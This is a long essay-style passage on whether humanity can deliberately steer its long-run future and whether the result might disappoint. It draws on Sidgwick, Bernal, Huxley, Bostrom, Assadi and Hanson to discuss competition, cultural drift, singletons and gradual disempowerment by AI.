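# Steering Humanity's Long-Run Future Toward an Outcome That May Disappoint

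## What it means to steer the future and to be disappointed by it

The long-run future of humanity is what happens to human civilisation, and whatever descends from it, over centuries, millennia or longer. Philosophers, economists and writers on technology ask whether people can steer it toward something they want and, less often, whether anyone would be glad of the result. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi observes that many writers consider only two possibilities, that humanity chooses its future or that it goes extinct. This leaves out futures that people live to see but did not choose, and futures that they chose and came to regret.

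### Steering, choosers and inhabitants

Steering means deliberately changing the far future, lastingly and in the intended direction, from what it would otherwise have been. Ben Garfinkel, who supervised Assadi's research, names the early Christians as a group with a fairly lasting influence on the world. But many of them expected the world to end soon, and medieval Christendom can hardly have been what they were working for, so it is much less clear that they steered the future. It is even harder to tell what would have happened without a group's efforts, since nobody can run history twice. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much* on Overcoming Bias, thinks that today's world is very nearly the one that would exist if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence it.

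Holden Karnofsky uses "steering" more hopefully in Cold Takes' *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* (2021), which compares the world to a ship. Rowers speed it toward its current destination by adding to science, technology and wealth. Those who steer try to reach a better destination, and Karnofsky's most mainstream example is work to limit climate change, which aims to avoid a particular outcome decades away. This definition of steering includes "better", but leaving it out is clearer, because a captain can deliberately change course, reach the new destination, and wish the ship had gone elsewhere.

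The choosers are the people who select an outcome, and the inhabitants are the people who later live in it. They are mostly the same people for a ten-year plan, but over several centuries the two groups do not overlap at all unless lives become much longer. The choosers can also be few. Assadi supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do almost all the work that humans can do, might one day make the most important decisions and enforce the laws. Assadi would count this as humanity choosing its future if some group of humans had at one point decided what goals to give the AGI systems. Assadi also counts any future that the dominant powers could have agreed on as a bargain, even if it leaves none of them completely satisfied. A future can therefore count as humanity's choice even if a great many people had no say in it and some of the choosers settled for second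 best.

### Desired, desirable and liked

An outcome is desired if the choosers want it beforehand, desirable if it is worth wanting, and liked if the people living in it enjoy or endorse it. Philosophers have long argued about the first two. John Stuart Mill argued that the only possible evidence that a thing is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only proof that a thing is visible is that people see it. G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), rejects the parallel because "visible" means able to be seen, while "desirable" means what people ought to desire, as "detestable" means what deserves to be detested. People have bad desires, so what they want cannot settle what is worth wanting.

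Henry Sidgwick draws the same distinction in *Methods of Ethics* by considering disappointment. A man drinks champagne knowing that it will disagree with him. He foresees the bad effects but does not "fore-feel" them. In other cases the thing itself disappoints him once he has it, like the Dead Sea apple that turns to ashes in the mouth. What people desire is therefore only an apparent good. Sidgwick proposes that the desirable is what a person would desire if they thought it attainable and could perfectly forecast, emotionally as well as intellectually, what having it would be like. Such a forecast is hard to make even for a glass of champagne, and people choosing a distant future have to forecast the feelings of people who do not yet exist.

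Asking the future's inhabitants whether they are disappointed does not quite settle whether their future is good. Sidgwick saw that some conduct changes what a person wants, so that he comes to prefer his lesser good and may die contented, never regretting it. Sidgwick therefore moves the test back to the moment of choice, where a person's good is what he would want now if he foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him. This gives the choosers a great deal of authority, though it may be their desires that are corrupt. Sidgwick finally prefers to define a person's ultimate good as what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason, which restores the "ought" that Moore insists on.

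Psychologists use a simpler vocabulary. In *Miswanting*, Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues (2012) define liking in terms of how a thing makes us feel, and wanting as a prediction of liking. This definition is attractive because it allows wanting to be mistaken, like any other prediction. But it fits a person choosing a holiday better than a generation choosing for its remote descendants, because that generation may want its language or religion to survive without having any view about how that will feel to anyone.

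An outcome is disappointing when somebody chose it, it came about, and a stated judge finds it worse than the choosers expected. A revolution that collapses before it can build anything is a failure rather than a disappointment, because the chosen outcome never came about. A hard bargain that turns out as hard as the parties foresaw is not a disappointment either. The choice of judge matters because choosers, inhabitants and outsiders can disagree about the same society.

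### Four cases

Control and satisfaction vary separately, as one example of each combination shows.

| | Liked | Disappointing |
|---|---|---|
| **Steered** | The founders of the United States wrote a constitution meant to last, and many who live under it endorse it. | In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the rulers design a placid, stable society, and it horrifies most readers. |
| **Unsteered** | Wealth, literacy and long lives spread without any overall plan, and most people are glad of them. | Farming displaced hunting and gathering through competition for land, and early farmers were hungrier and sicker. |

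None of the four is a pure case. Assadi cites enduring constitutions as evidence that deliberate decisions can shape events, at least over centuries. John Adams, whom Assadi quotes, expected in 1787 that America's institutions would take thousands of years to wear out, and warned that if they started wrong, only accident would return them to the right path. Only a little over two centuries have passed since then. The country's inhabitants also included the people whom its constitution left in slavery, and nobody would cite them as satisfied.

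*Brave New World* is fiction, but it is a useful example because its rulers get what they aimed at. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) describes how the novel's ten world controllers keep a caste society docile with conditioning, biotechnology and a drug called soma, and how each caste is taught in its sleep that it is the best one to belong to. Most of the inhabitants are content, so the novel belongs in the left-hand column if they judge the outcome, and in the right-hand column if the reader does.

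Assadi points out that most people alive today are wealthy, long-lived and literate compared with nearly everyone before them. Karnofsky's best case for rowing, in Cold Takes, is that "We don't know why, but it seems to be going well." But he also gives much of the credit to civil rights movements, social safety nets and foreign aid, all of which people chose, although nobody chose the modern world as a whole.

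Farming is "disappointing" only in a loose sense, since no one chose it with expectations that it could fail to meet. The geographer Jared Diamond called it "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because no one chose it.

Assadi is equally careful in defining the unsteered case, an "evolutionary future", as one in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition leaves open whether such a world is good. Assadi thinks that what competition favours may be related to what is good, since the present world contains many good things and is largely a product of competition, but finds it strange to assume that the relation is perfect. Deliberate choice presumably also improves the odds of a good result, but only evidence can show by how much.

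### What "losing control of the future" can mean

"Loss of control" comes up constantly in discussions of advanced AI, often with a narrow meaning. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Garfinkel discusses a broader sense, in which humanity loses control of its future. This assumes that humanity had such control in the first place. Looking back ten thousand years, Garfinkel finds that no one decided that complex states would arise, that slavery would become common or that social hierarchies would harden, and that no one chose the transition to the modern world or even really understood it. No generation can choose humanity's future as long as competition is strong or random drift is substantial.

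Garfinkel suggests three clearer worries that people may have in mind.

- **Less influence.** Even the most powerful individuals might have unusually little say over their own lives or the world around them. Garfinkel's comparison is with the film *The Matrix*. Its captive humans may have no less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives.
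- **More dissatisfaction.** Future people might dislike their world to an unusual degree, with more of their preferences unfulfilled.
- **A missed chance.** Humanity may have a rare opportunity to take control for the first time, by coordinating strongly and then locking certain things in, and it might let the opportunity pass.

Of these worries, only the missed chance is about steering. People could be dissatisfied even with a world that their ancestors chose with great care. None of these worries requires AI systems that disobey. Garfinkel thinks a missed chance might resemble the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which failed for political rather than engineering reasons.

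Some readers of the post suggested a stronger version. Humanity may never have had control but always had the potential for it, and could lose that potential. Or AI may take control one way or another, making the transition both the first and last opportunity to shape the future. The reader who proposed this admitted that the transition is less likely to be the only opportunity than one of several. Garfinkel accepts that the arrival of AI could turn out much worse by present values than farming did by the values of hunter-gatherers, but considers this separate from how free people will be to choose. Garfinkel adds that missing the chance is bad only if the generation that had it would have chosen something better than the default, a condition that enthusiasts for taking control tend to overlook.

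### Bernal and Huxley

The idea that a species might direct its own development is older than computers. Bostrom traces it through the Marquis de Condorcet, who wondered in the eighteenth century whether human improvement had any limit, to the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who predicted in his essay *Daedalus* (1923) that people would control their own genetics. Haldane's essay led to a run of books about the future, one of which was specifically about the difference between choosing a future and liking it.

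J. D. Bernal, then a young Cambridge scientist, opened *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) with "the future of desire and the future of fate", which he said human reason has never learnt to keep apart. Desire misleads forecasters most about the near future, where they still care about the people involved. When they consider the distant future, they instead mistake the accidents of their own society for laws of the universe. Bernal thought human desires were already becoming the chief agent of change in the universe, but that "the actual change is so rarely the desired change". In the terms set out above, this means that people have enormous influence but do very little steering.

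Bernal also predicted that humans would colonise space and replace most of the body with machinery, and gave something like this programme about an even chance. The "devil" of the title is human desire and confusion. Bernal considered it the hardest of the three enemies to deal with because people can barely understand their present desires, let alone predict what those desires will become. In a 1968 foreword, Bernal still thought this was the most important part of the book, though its language was too Freudian.

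Desires are awkward for anyone planning far ahead because fulfilling them changes them. People seek the future they want, Bernal writes, and "in achieving it we become different; becoming different we desire something new". Bernal doubts that an educated Athenian would see modern civilisation as a worthy culmination of Athenian efforts. The last chapter describes a darker case, in which a scientific elite might leave for space and keep the rest of mankind on Earth in a "human zoo", so well managed that its inhabitants never notice. Bernal remarks that this should please both sides. The chapter ends by asking whether people who finally see the future as a product of their own actions will turn away from what offends their earliest desires, or change those desires.

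*The Man of the Future*, a review published in New Zealand's *Taranaki Daily News* in December 1929, asked whether the scientist, as a man, wanted these things himself. The reviewer thought Bernal could answer this objection only by supposing that future man would learn to desire "his own grim handiwork". The objection is fair, because if the inhabitants' desires will adapt to whatever the choosers build, their approval is poor evidence that the choosers built well.

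The biologist Julian Huxley was more cheerful in *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957). He wrote that it was as if man had suddenly become "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", without being asked whether he wanted the post and without being able to refuse it. In his view, people are determining the future direction of evolution on Earth whether or not they know what they are doing, which is again influence rather than steering. Huxley describes steering when he claims that the species can transcend itself "if it wishes", a belief he proposed to call transhumanism. Most of the difficulty lies in that condition, since a species has no single will and its members compete.

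Huxley recognised the risk of a bad choice. He made it the new managing director's first task to explore human nature and find out what was possible for it. In the preface, written with the Nazi camps and the Communist purges in mind, he admitted that people control only external nature and have yet to conquer their own. But he expected the discontent to be temporary and the process to end well. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Huxley, Julian*, his brother Aldous's *Brave New World* (1932) radically undermines the hopes for a scientifically directed future that Julian had published a year earlier. The record of the eugenics movement supports Aldous's doubts. Its supporters, many of them progressives, also meant to improve the species, and Bostrom reports that in the United States alone the authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, under programmes that almost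 everyone now condemns.

### Two claims that can both be true

This history leads to the claims that people can direct the long-run future and that they, or those who come after them, may not like what they choose.

Those who doubt that anyone can direct the future point to ignorance and to competition, which puts anyone who holds back at a disadvantage. Assadi notes that choosing the future would take a great deal of knowledge about distant consequences, and leaves open whether anyone could have it. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes, can find few if any cases of people foreseeing a particular development more than ten or twenty years away and successfully intervening in it, though he thinks climate change and advanced AI are now visible enough to make the attempt worthwhile. The possibility of lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before, is a reason to think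 the future can be directed. The claim that people may dislike the result rests on different evidence, starting with what psychologists call miswanting, which is wanting things that you don't like when you get them.

People can steer the future and still be disappointed by it, because bringing about an outcome and judging it in advance are different abilities. Steering takes power, agreement and a grasp of causes. People can have all of these without knowing what it will be like to live in the result, or whether it is worth having. A government might know how to keep an institution in place for a thousand years without knowing whether anyone will want it after fifty. The problem gets worse the further ahead people steer, because those who live with the result have more time to become unlike those who chose it, and any safeguard that keeps a good choice from being undone will also keep a bad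 one in place.

The claims are also connected, because a disappointing outcome, in the strict sense, is one that somebody chose and reached, so only people who can steer can be disappointed. If competition determines everything, later generations may be miserable, but not because anyone chose the wrong outcome. Disappointment also doesn't show that the steering failed. In Sidgwick's example, the man does get hold of the apple, though he finds ashes in it. And where the course nobody chose would have been tolerable, as it has been for many people since the industrial revolution, a generation that took control and chose badly could leave its successors worse off than one that never had the chance to steer.

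## Competition and drift as reasons to think no one chooses the future

Some people doubt that anyone chooses the long-run future, because people, firms and states compete with one another and no one chooses the combined result of their choices. These doubters can still accept that people make plans, pass laws and found religions, sometimes with distant generations in mind. Their argument has four steps.

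1. Many actors pursue their own ends, and nobody commands all of them.
2. Some ways of living, working or governing help those who adopt them to multiply, win conflicts or attract imitators.
3. These ways spread, whether or not anyone wanted a world full of them.
4. Nothing stops or redirects the process for long enough to matter.

If this is true, the distant future will consist largely of whatever outcompeted the alternatives, and people will get what they want only to the extent that it happens to be what wins. Few would dispute that advantageous practices tend to spread. Most of the disagreement is about whether anything can stop the spread of practices people don't want.

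In Assadi's account, an evolutionary future comes from competition that nobody designed. A future that people chose may still include firms competing for customers and politicians competing for votes, because people can use competition as a tool. Assadi describes two ways unplanned competition could settle the long run. If technology eventually stops improving, one set of practices may stay advantageous, and therefore dominant, indefinitely. Or competition may change what the actors value, so that if people later get a chance to choose, they will choose according to the changed values.

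### The rise of farming

Assadi's main historical example is agriculture. Farming yields more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win, and the hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived by farming. Nobody could have stopped this, because Stone Age people had no way of coordinating across a continent, let alone the world. A band that foresaw the whole process and refused to farm would only have been easier to displace.

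Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen this outcome, because early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than foragers. Reviews by the anthropologists Clark Spencer Larsen (1995) and Patricia Lambert (2009) support this claim about health. Lambert's title, *Health versus Fitness*, uses "fitness" in the biological sense of leaving more descendants, which a community can do while its members are sicker, provided there are enough of them. Much of the evidence comes from skeletons, since anaemia, infection and interrupted growth can leave marks on bones and teeth. But skeletons can mislead, because an illness has to last a while before it marks a bone, so a damaged skeleton may belong to someone who survived what killed others quickly.

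The case also has gaps because nobody recorded what foragers thought of farming, and they might have cared about things other than health. Assadi presents territorial competition as plausible rather than established, citing genetic work by Robert Sokal and colleagues (1991) which suggests that farming spread through Europe as farmers moved. If some foragers took up farming because they liked it, they did make a choice, but only about how to live in their own valley.

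### How small an advantage is enough

Competition can have this effect without battles. Suppose two ways of life coexist and one grows 0.1% a year faster than the other, perhaps because its followers have slightly more children or win slightly more converts. The ratio of the faster group's share to the slower group's then grows as e^(0.001t), where t is in years.

If the faster group starts with 1% of the population, its ratio to the rest is 1 to 99. To reach 99% of the population, that ratio must rise to 99 to 1, a 9,801-fold increase (99 × 99). Dividing the natural logarithm of 9,801, about 9.19, by a growth advantage of 0.001 (0.1%) a year gives about 9,200 years. With an advantage of 1% a year, the same change takes about 920 years.

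People living through the slower version would hardly notice it, and nobody would ever face a moment of decision. Over an eighty-year lifetime, the group's share would grow from 1% to about 1.08%, and after a thousand years it would still be under 3%.

The example assumes that the advantage stays the same for nine thousand years, that the groups don't copy each other, and that nobody steps in. None of these assumptions fits the modern world well. Assadi points out that technology now changes too fast for selection to keep up. Practices that suit one level of technology have no time to take over before the next level arrives. But if technology slows down or stops changing, small advantages will again have time to add up.

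### Bostrom's two scenarios

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to the far future in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep leading somewhere good because it has so far. The record is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began, before anyone there could think about the matter, everyone able to look back would live on the remaining planets and see a history of success. And even if past progress was close to inevitable, nothing guarantees that it will continue.

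Bostrom's first scenario, the "Mindless Outsourcers", begins with mind uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. Uploads copy themselves and compete for work. They find it cheaper to buy arithmetic from a specialist module than to do it themselves, and later find the same for language and finally for managing their own lives. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient and gradually lose out. The result might be a very rich and complex economy with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom's objection is that nobody would be left to enjoy the wealth. He does not object to machines replacing humans, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

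In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are still conscious but have given up love, humour, games, art and sport. People have a taste for such things because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a different economy, the fittest worker might be one who prefers non-stop drudgery.

Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a form of showing off, the way the peacock's tail has. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Auditors could also certify a person's abilities more efficiently than display can, just as lenders today look at bank statements rather than Rolex watches. Bostrom adds that some displays aren't worth preserving, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth.

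People today are not under anything like this pressure, which is an obvious objection to the argument. Bostrom answers that humanity is in an evolutionary disequilibrium. Many couples have far fewer children than they could support, and human children take years to mature, so economies have been able to grow faster than populations. Uploads would have no such delay and might double their numbers in days. If one type of upload grew 1% a day faster than another, it would go from 1% to 99% of the population in about two and a half years.

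Bostrom distinguishes two ways a way of life can lose: its followers can run out of resources and die out, or their share of the population and its wealth can shrink even though their numbers don't fall. The arithmetic above establishes only the second kind of loss. Bostrom considers that a disaster too, because the winners would take up space, sunlight and matter that others could have put to better use, but someone who mainly wants their own way of life to survive need not agree.

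#### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could prevent them

If we are heading toward either scenario, Bostrom sees two possible remedies. One is to try to prevent the joyless competitors from arising. Error-checking could rule out random mutations in software minds, but not unexpected changes from learning, growth and recombining modules. Preventing those too might require banning experimentation altogether, which Bostrom thinks is undesirable in itself. Besides, some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if they could.

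The more promising remedy is for a government to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their consciousness and their interests, so that these minds could prosper without anyone having to ban the others. Bostrom does not expect a free market alone to sustain such minds. The more productive minds might rob the rest, or buy the laws they want. The people who value a full life might gradually stop valuing it. The survival of such people is also a public good, so everyone might want it but leave others to pay for it.

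A single country could not keep up these taxes and subsidies for long. Unless the policies happened to raise its output, it would fall behind rivals that pursued only output, and selection would resume among countries instead of among individuals. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution, because it could be inefficient without losing to outside competitors. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of great powers, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code so widely shared that it enforces itself. It could leave most of daily life alone.

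The conclusion is conditional. Bostrom does not predict either scenario, and he warns that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. He also assumes that rivals can always reach one another. A country that its neighbours could not conquer, buy out or crowd out could remain inefficient, and this exception is important in Assadi's treatment of the problem.

### A version that needs only ordinary AI

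A more recent version of the argument, usually called gradual disempowerment, doesn't assume uploads or AI systems that disobey. Governments, economies and cultures serve people tolerably well today, partly because they depend on people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, the dependence weakens. A firm that keeps people in jobs a machine does better has higher costs than its rivals, and a state that waits for human officials to deliberate is slower than one that doesn't. Each actor therefore has a reason to hand a little more over to AI, even if all of them would prefer to stop.

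People could gradually lose their influence over the institutions they live under, with no way to regain it, even if no AI system seizes power. Proponents of this argument class such a loss as an existential catastrophe because humanity would permanently lose most of its potential. They want ways to measure how much influence people still have, and policies to protect it.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from losing economic importance to losing political power. Most rich countries look after children and retired people, who do little paid work. But these groups live among working relatives who vote and pay taxes, and no society has yet had to manage without such workers.

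### What could stop competition

Assadi asks what would have to exist for people to override competition, and finds three possibilities.

**World government.** A government with a worldwide monopoly on force could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. It might form voluntarily, as national elites merge and international bodies acquire real powers, or by conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi notes that a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15% to something like 95%. The historical evidence is mixed, since the largest political units have grown from bands to superpowers but no state has ever ruled the world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time Earth can still support life.

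**Strong multilateral coordination.** Independent actors can also agree to hold back. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, solved their overfishing problem by limiting licences, dividing the waters into numbered spots, drawing lots for them, and moving along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves.

States have trouble settling disputes peacefully because they hide their strength from one another and cannot bind themselves to agreements. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some resources. Dividing the resources 60/40 would spare both of them the fighting, but nothing stops the stronger country from demanding more later. Technology might help, for instance through money held in escrow or machines that enforce treaties automatically, but it might also help states cheat. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write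 nuclear inspection software that looked legitimate but secretly allowed cheating. With the winning program, a country could pass off an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead, and so get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

If defence is far easier than attack, a group can ignore its competitors without losing its future to them. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life while farmers were taking over the continents, because for a long time farmers had no ships that could reach them. Distances in space might one day give similar protection.

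#### A lower bound

Assadi turns the three conditions into a way of estimating how likely an evolutionary future is. If such a future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability cannot be lower than the probability that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these)

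Assadi gives no estimates, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose there is a 50% chance that there will be no world government, a 60% chance that without one strong coordination will also fail, and a 50% chance that defence will have no strong advantage if both are missing. The lower bound is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, or 15%. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might fail to control competition, or might collapse. A 10% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first would reduce the 15% to 13.5%.

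Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future takes a particular set of very confident beliefs. The confidence required is slightly less extreme than it sounds, since someone who gives each condition an 80% chance, even after the earlier ones have failed, gets a bound of 0.8%. But the failures are probably correlated. States that have refused to form a common government are likely to distrust one another's treaties, so the later probabilities should be lower than they would be if each condition were considered alone.

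The more serious problem is the assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable if none of these conditions holds. Assadi defines such a future as one that goes in a direction almost no one would have chosen, but unrestrained competition could lead somewhere that many people would have been content to choose. Someone who thought this as likely as not would have to halve the 15%.

### Costly customs, treaties and patience

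Many modern practices persist even though competition should eliminate them. Assadi mentions that many countries regulate civilian nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Relaxing the rules would presumably give them more energy and less illness from pollution. Assadi admits that the example is controversial, but most people can think of their own. If competition were as strict as the argument requires, countries with disadvantageous rules would already be copying the others or losing out to them.

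This is good evidence about the present but weaker evidence about the long run, because the countries in question are rich enough to waste resources. If there is a limit to how much wealth people can extract from given resources, income per head must eventually stop growing, and population growth might then push it back toward subsistence. The last few centuries would then have been a short break between two eras of scarcity. A return to scarcity isn't inevitable either, since it depends on people choosing to have more children than they do now.

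Treaties are a more direct reply, because in them competitors agree to stop. Assadi's example is the successful campaign to limit CFCs, the gases used in refrigerators and aerosols that were damaging the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase them out, and every country eventually joined. States gave up something useful for the sake of a result decades away. But this was an easy case, because industry could develop substitutes and no country made itself vulnerable to a rival by changing its refrigerants. Giving up a decisive military or economic technology would be much more dangerous for any country whose rivals might be cheating. The ozone treaty therefore shows that states can coordinate, but not that they can do so when the stakes of competition are highest.

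In *Can goodness compete?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith asks whether people who care about something other than winning must lose to people who care only about winning. One hopeful answer, which Assadi traces to Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, is that they can wait. A group that loves music, for example, can compete as ruthlessly as anyone while competition lasts and return to music once it is safe from its rivals. Until then, it behaves just like a group that cares only about growth, so selection doesn't favor either group.

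For this to work, competition has to end at some point, perhaps because defence becomes easy. The group also has to want music just as much after ages without it. Bernal's remark that people become different in achieving what they want is a reason to doubt that it would. In the meantime, the group would be living in something close to Bostrom's world of all work and no fun.

*The Choice Transition* makes the more ambitious argument that a deliberate effort to steer the future might keep its influence forever, if it ever gained enough. Past forces shaped the world without regard to what would succeed them, but a deliberate effort could anticipate its successors and shape them too. If one did gain lasting influence, the record of competition so far would be a poor guide to the future, because it would cover only the period before anyone could steer. AGI that enforces rules is one possible means,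 and much of the argument depends on whether such arrangements could last.

### Hanson's river

Robin Hanson doubts that anyone will soon be able to steer humanity's long-run future. On Overcoming Bias, he compares humanity to a person clinging to a log in the rapids of a wide, murky river at night. Wondering which river would be nicer, or making for the best-looking spot ahead, won't help the swimmer, because most spots are out of reach. The swimmer should look hard for the few within reach, allow for limited stamina, and swim neither too early nor too late. The world has no government, its organisations rarely plan more than a decade ahead, and people coordinate less well over larger distances and longer times. Hanson would therefore begin by working out what will happen if nobody does anything.

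The swimmer comparison allows for some steering. Avoiding a rock may save the swimmer's life, and avoiding a catastrophe would alter the long-run future as much as anything could. But Hanson rejects the idea of picking a destination. His claim that our ancestors' efforts made almost no difference is harder to assess. A reader of the full contest essay, Hanson's *Look Hard Then Steer Slightly*, proposed testing it by asking whether the twentieth century could have gone very differently if the dominant powers had steered differently. That is a good exercise, but if a century could easily have gone differently, that doesn't necessarily mean anyone could have directed it, since a stray bullet that would have changed everything is evidence of luck more than of control.

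In *Do We Rule Our Fate?*, Hanson challenges the view that people have already escaped from evolution. On this view, parents will use technology to choose taller, cleverer and better-looking children, but nothing very strange, so people will still be recognisably human in five hundred years. Dogs look so different from their ancestors because humans controlled their breeding, and they would presumably have changed much less if they had controlled it themselves.

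Hanson replies that five hundred years is a very long time at the current pace, since an economy growing at 4% a year would become about 300 million times larger. Among creatures with preferences, from primates to human organisations, what the early versions wanted has had little influence on what the later versions became, and he sees no reason why today's parents should be an exception. They could be an exception only if neither selection nor drift changed preferences much over the whole period. With new technology, designs no longer have to be stored in DNA, but they will still vary, and some will still spread faster than others. Hanson allows that people might control the process one day, given enough coordination and foresight.

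### Cultural drift

Hanson's recent work is about cultural drift, a different way of not choosing the future. On The Not Unreasonable Podcast, he said he expected competition to remain strong and called this one of the most reliable guides to strange future worlds. But since publishing *Beware Cultural Drift* in April 2024, the first item in *My Culture Posts*, he has argued that competition among whole cultures has become too weak. The two views are compatible because firms and technologies can compete fiercely while marriage customs, moral rules and ideas about status hardly compete at all.

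In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson says that only some ways of life can sustain themselves in a given environment, and the environment keeps changing. Selection keeps a population of cultures viable if there are many cultures, failure has severe consequences, the environment changes slowly, and the cultures don't drift much. Hanson compares this to driving on a winding road. A car stays on the road if the driver goes slowly and sees clearly, and comes off it if enough of these conditions get worse together. He thinks all four conditions for selection have got worse over the past three centuries.

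| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of cultures** | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, of about a thousand people each | One or two hundred national cultures, with a single culture shared by the world's elites |
| **Cost of failure** | War, famine and disease soon finished off a culture that went wrong | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates are the main pressure left |
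| **Pace of change** | The world economy doubled about every thousand years | It doubles in less than twenty |
| **Attitude to change** | Each generation tried to live as the last one had | People admire activists who campaign for new values |

The argument applies to norms that a whole society has to share, such as marriage laws. These improve only if many societies have different norms and some of them do better. Innovation that one person can try alone, such as an engineer's new tool, is doing well. Hanson supports the argument with analogies from biology and business. He says that more of today's species descend from life in small, fragmented habitats than from life in large ones, and that industries with many small firms innovate more. His interviewer objected that cultures lack clear boundaries, since a finance department may learn more from other companies' finance departments than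 from its own engineers.

Economics provides some indirect support for the importance of variety. Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2026), in *Cultural Evolution*, link ancestral diversity to societies' capacity to adapt, using evidence that includes folklore and music. They also find that diversity can persist even as a common environment and shared norms make people more alike, which fits less well with Hanson's picture of a world that has merged into one culture.

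Hanson regards falling birth rates as the clearest symptom of cultural drift. He expects population to shrink and innovation to stop within 50 to 100 years. Over the following centuries, the descendants of insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), would build a new civilisation. Activists and parents choose particular changes, but nobody would have planned the overall result, just as nobody planned the spread of farming.

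#### Critics of the argument

*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay that grew out of the interview, accepts that modern culture is badly maladapted but doubts the collapse Hanson predicts. His prediction about innovation relies on economic models in which new ideas depend on the number of people, and Charles Jones, who wrote a leading paper of this kind, says that his results are not a forecast. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think that universities and other specialised institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He concedes that AI able to do human work cheaply could keep innovation going, but he doubts that it will arrive in time. Given how quickly AI has advanced, that doubt is now one of the least secure parts of his forecast.

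*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a different objection: if the Amish replace a culture that fails to reproduce itself, selection is working as it should. Hanson asks people to look at their culture from the outside, but the losses he warns of, such as liberal values and several centuries of progress, are losses only to people who value those things. A reply in the comments, evidently by Hanson, accepts this. It says that Romans who liked their culture had reason to prevent a Christian one from replacing it, and that the outside view serves to warn them of the threat. The objection does not dispute the mechanism, but it shows that "maladaptive" means unlikely to last rather than bad.

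#### Steering as the cure

Although Hanson thinks that humanity can't steer much, his remedy in *The End of Culture* is to replace accidental cultural change with deliberate steering. People would need to learn how to monitor and manage cultures, perhaps by practising on companies, and they would need governments much better at achieving their assigned goals. They would also need to value adaptation itself, or at least some goal that a collapsing civilisation would fail to reach, such as having a million people living in space by an early date. In October 2026 Hanson was still looking for methods, and warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

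Hanson thinks that changing people's values will be the hardest part. Letting capitalism run almost everything, including government and fertility, would promote adaptation indirectly, but he acknowledges that most people hate the idea. As the essay quoted above also points out, people want to save what they treasure in their culture from natural selection, yet on his account, refusing to submit to selection is killing that culture. If his programme succeeded, people would be steering in the full sense, but toward whatever survives, and only after giving up some of the values that made them want to steer.

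## Whether the distant effects of a choice can be foreseen

Even if competition and drift left room for a choice, the people making it would need to know its effects. A medieval king might found schools so that his people will still speak their language in a thousand years. His plan could fail in three ways.

- **The effect fades.** The schools close after a few generations and the language dies out, or it would have survived without any schools. In both cases the distant future is much as it would have been had the king done nothing.
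- **The effect lasts, but nobody could have predicted it.** The schools produce a literate class whose grandchildren lead a revolt, and the conquerors who put it down ban the language. The king has changed the next thousand years, but against his own intention.
- **Nobody had thought of the possibility.** Printing, radio and recorded sound change what it takes for a language to survive. The king could not have judged these things likely or unlikely, because he had no idea of them.

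A choice doesn't steer the long-run future if its effects fade or can't be predicted. Possibilities the king hasn't imagined cause trouble earlier, when he forms his intention, because he is comparing futures he can't fully describe.

### Effects that fade

A common objection to working on the distant future is that the effects of present actions "wash out". The philosopher William MacAskill tries to answer it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks a good answer has to identify effects that could easily not have happened, that will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, and that predictably change how good the future is. He calls such effects persistent path-dependence.

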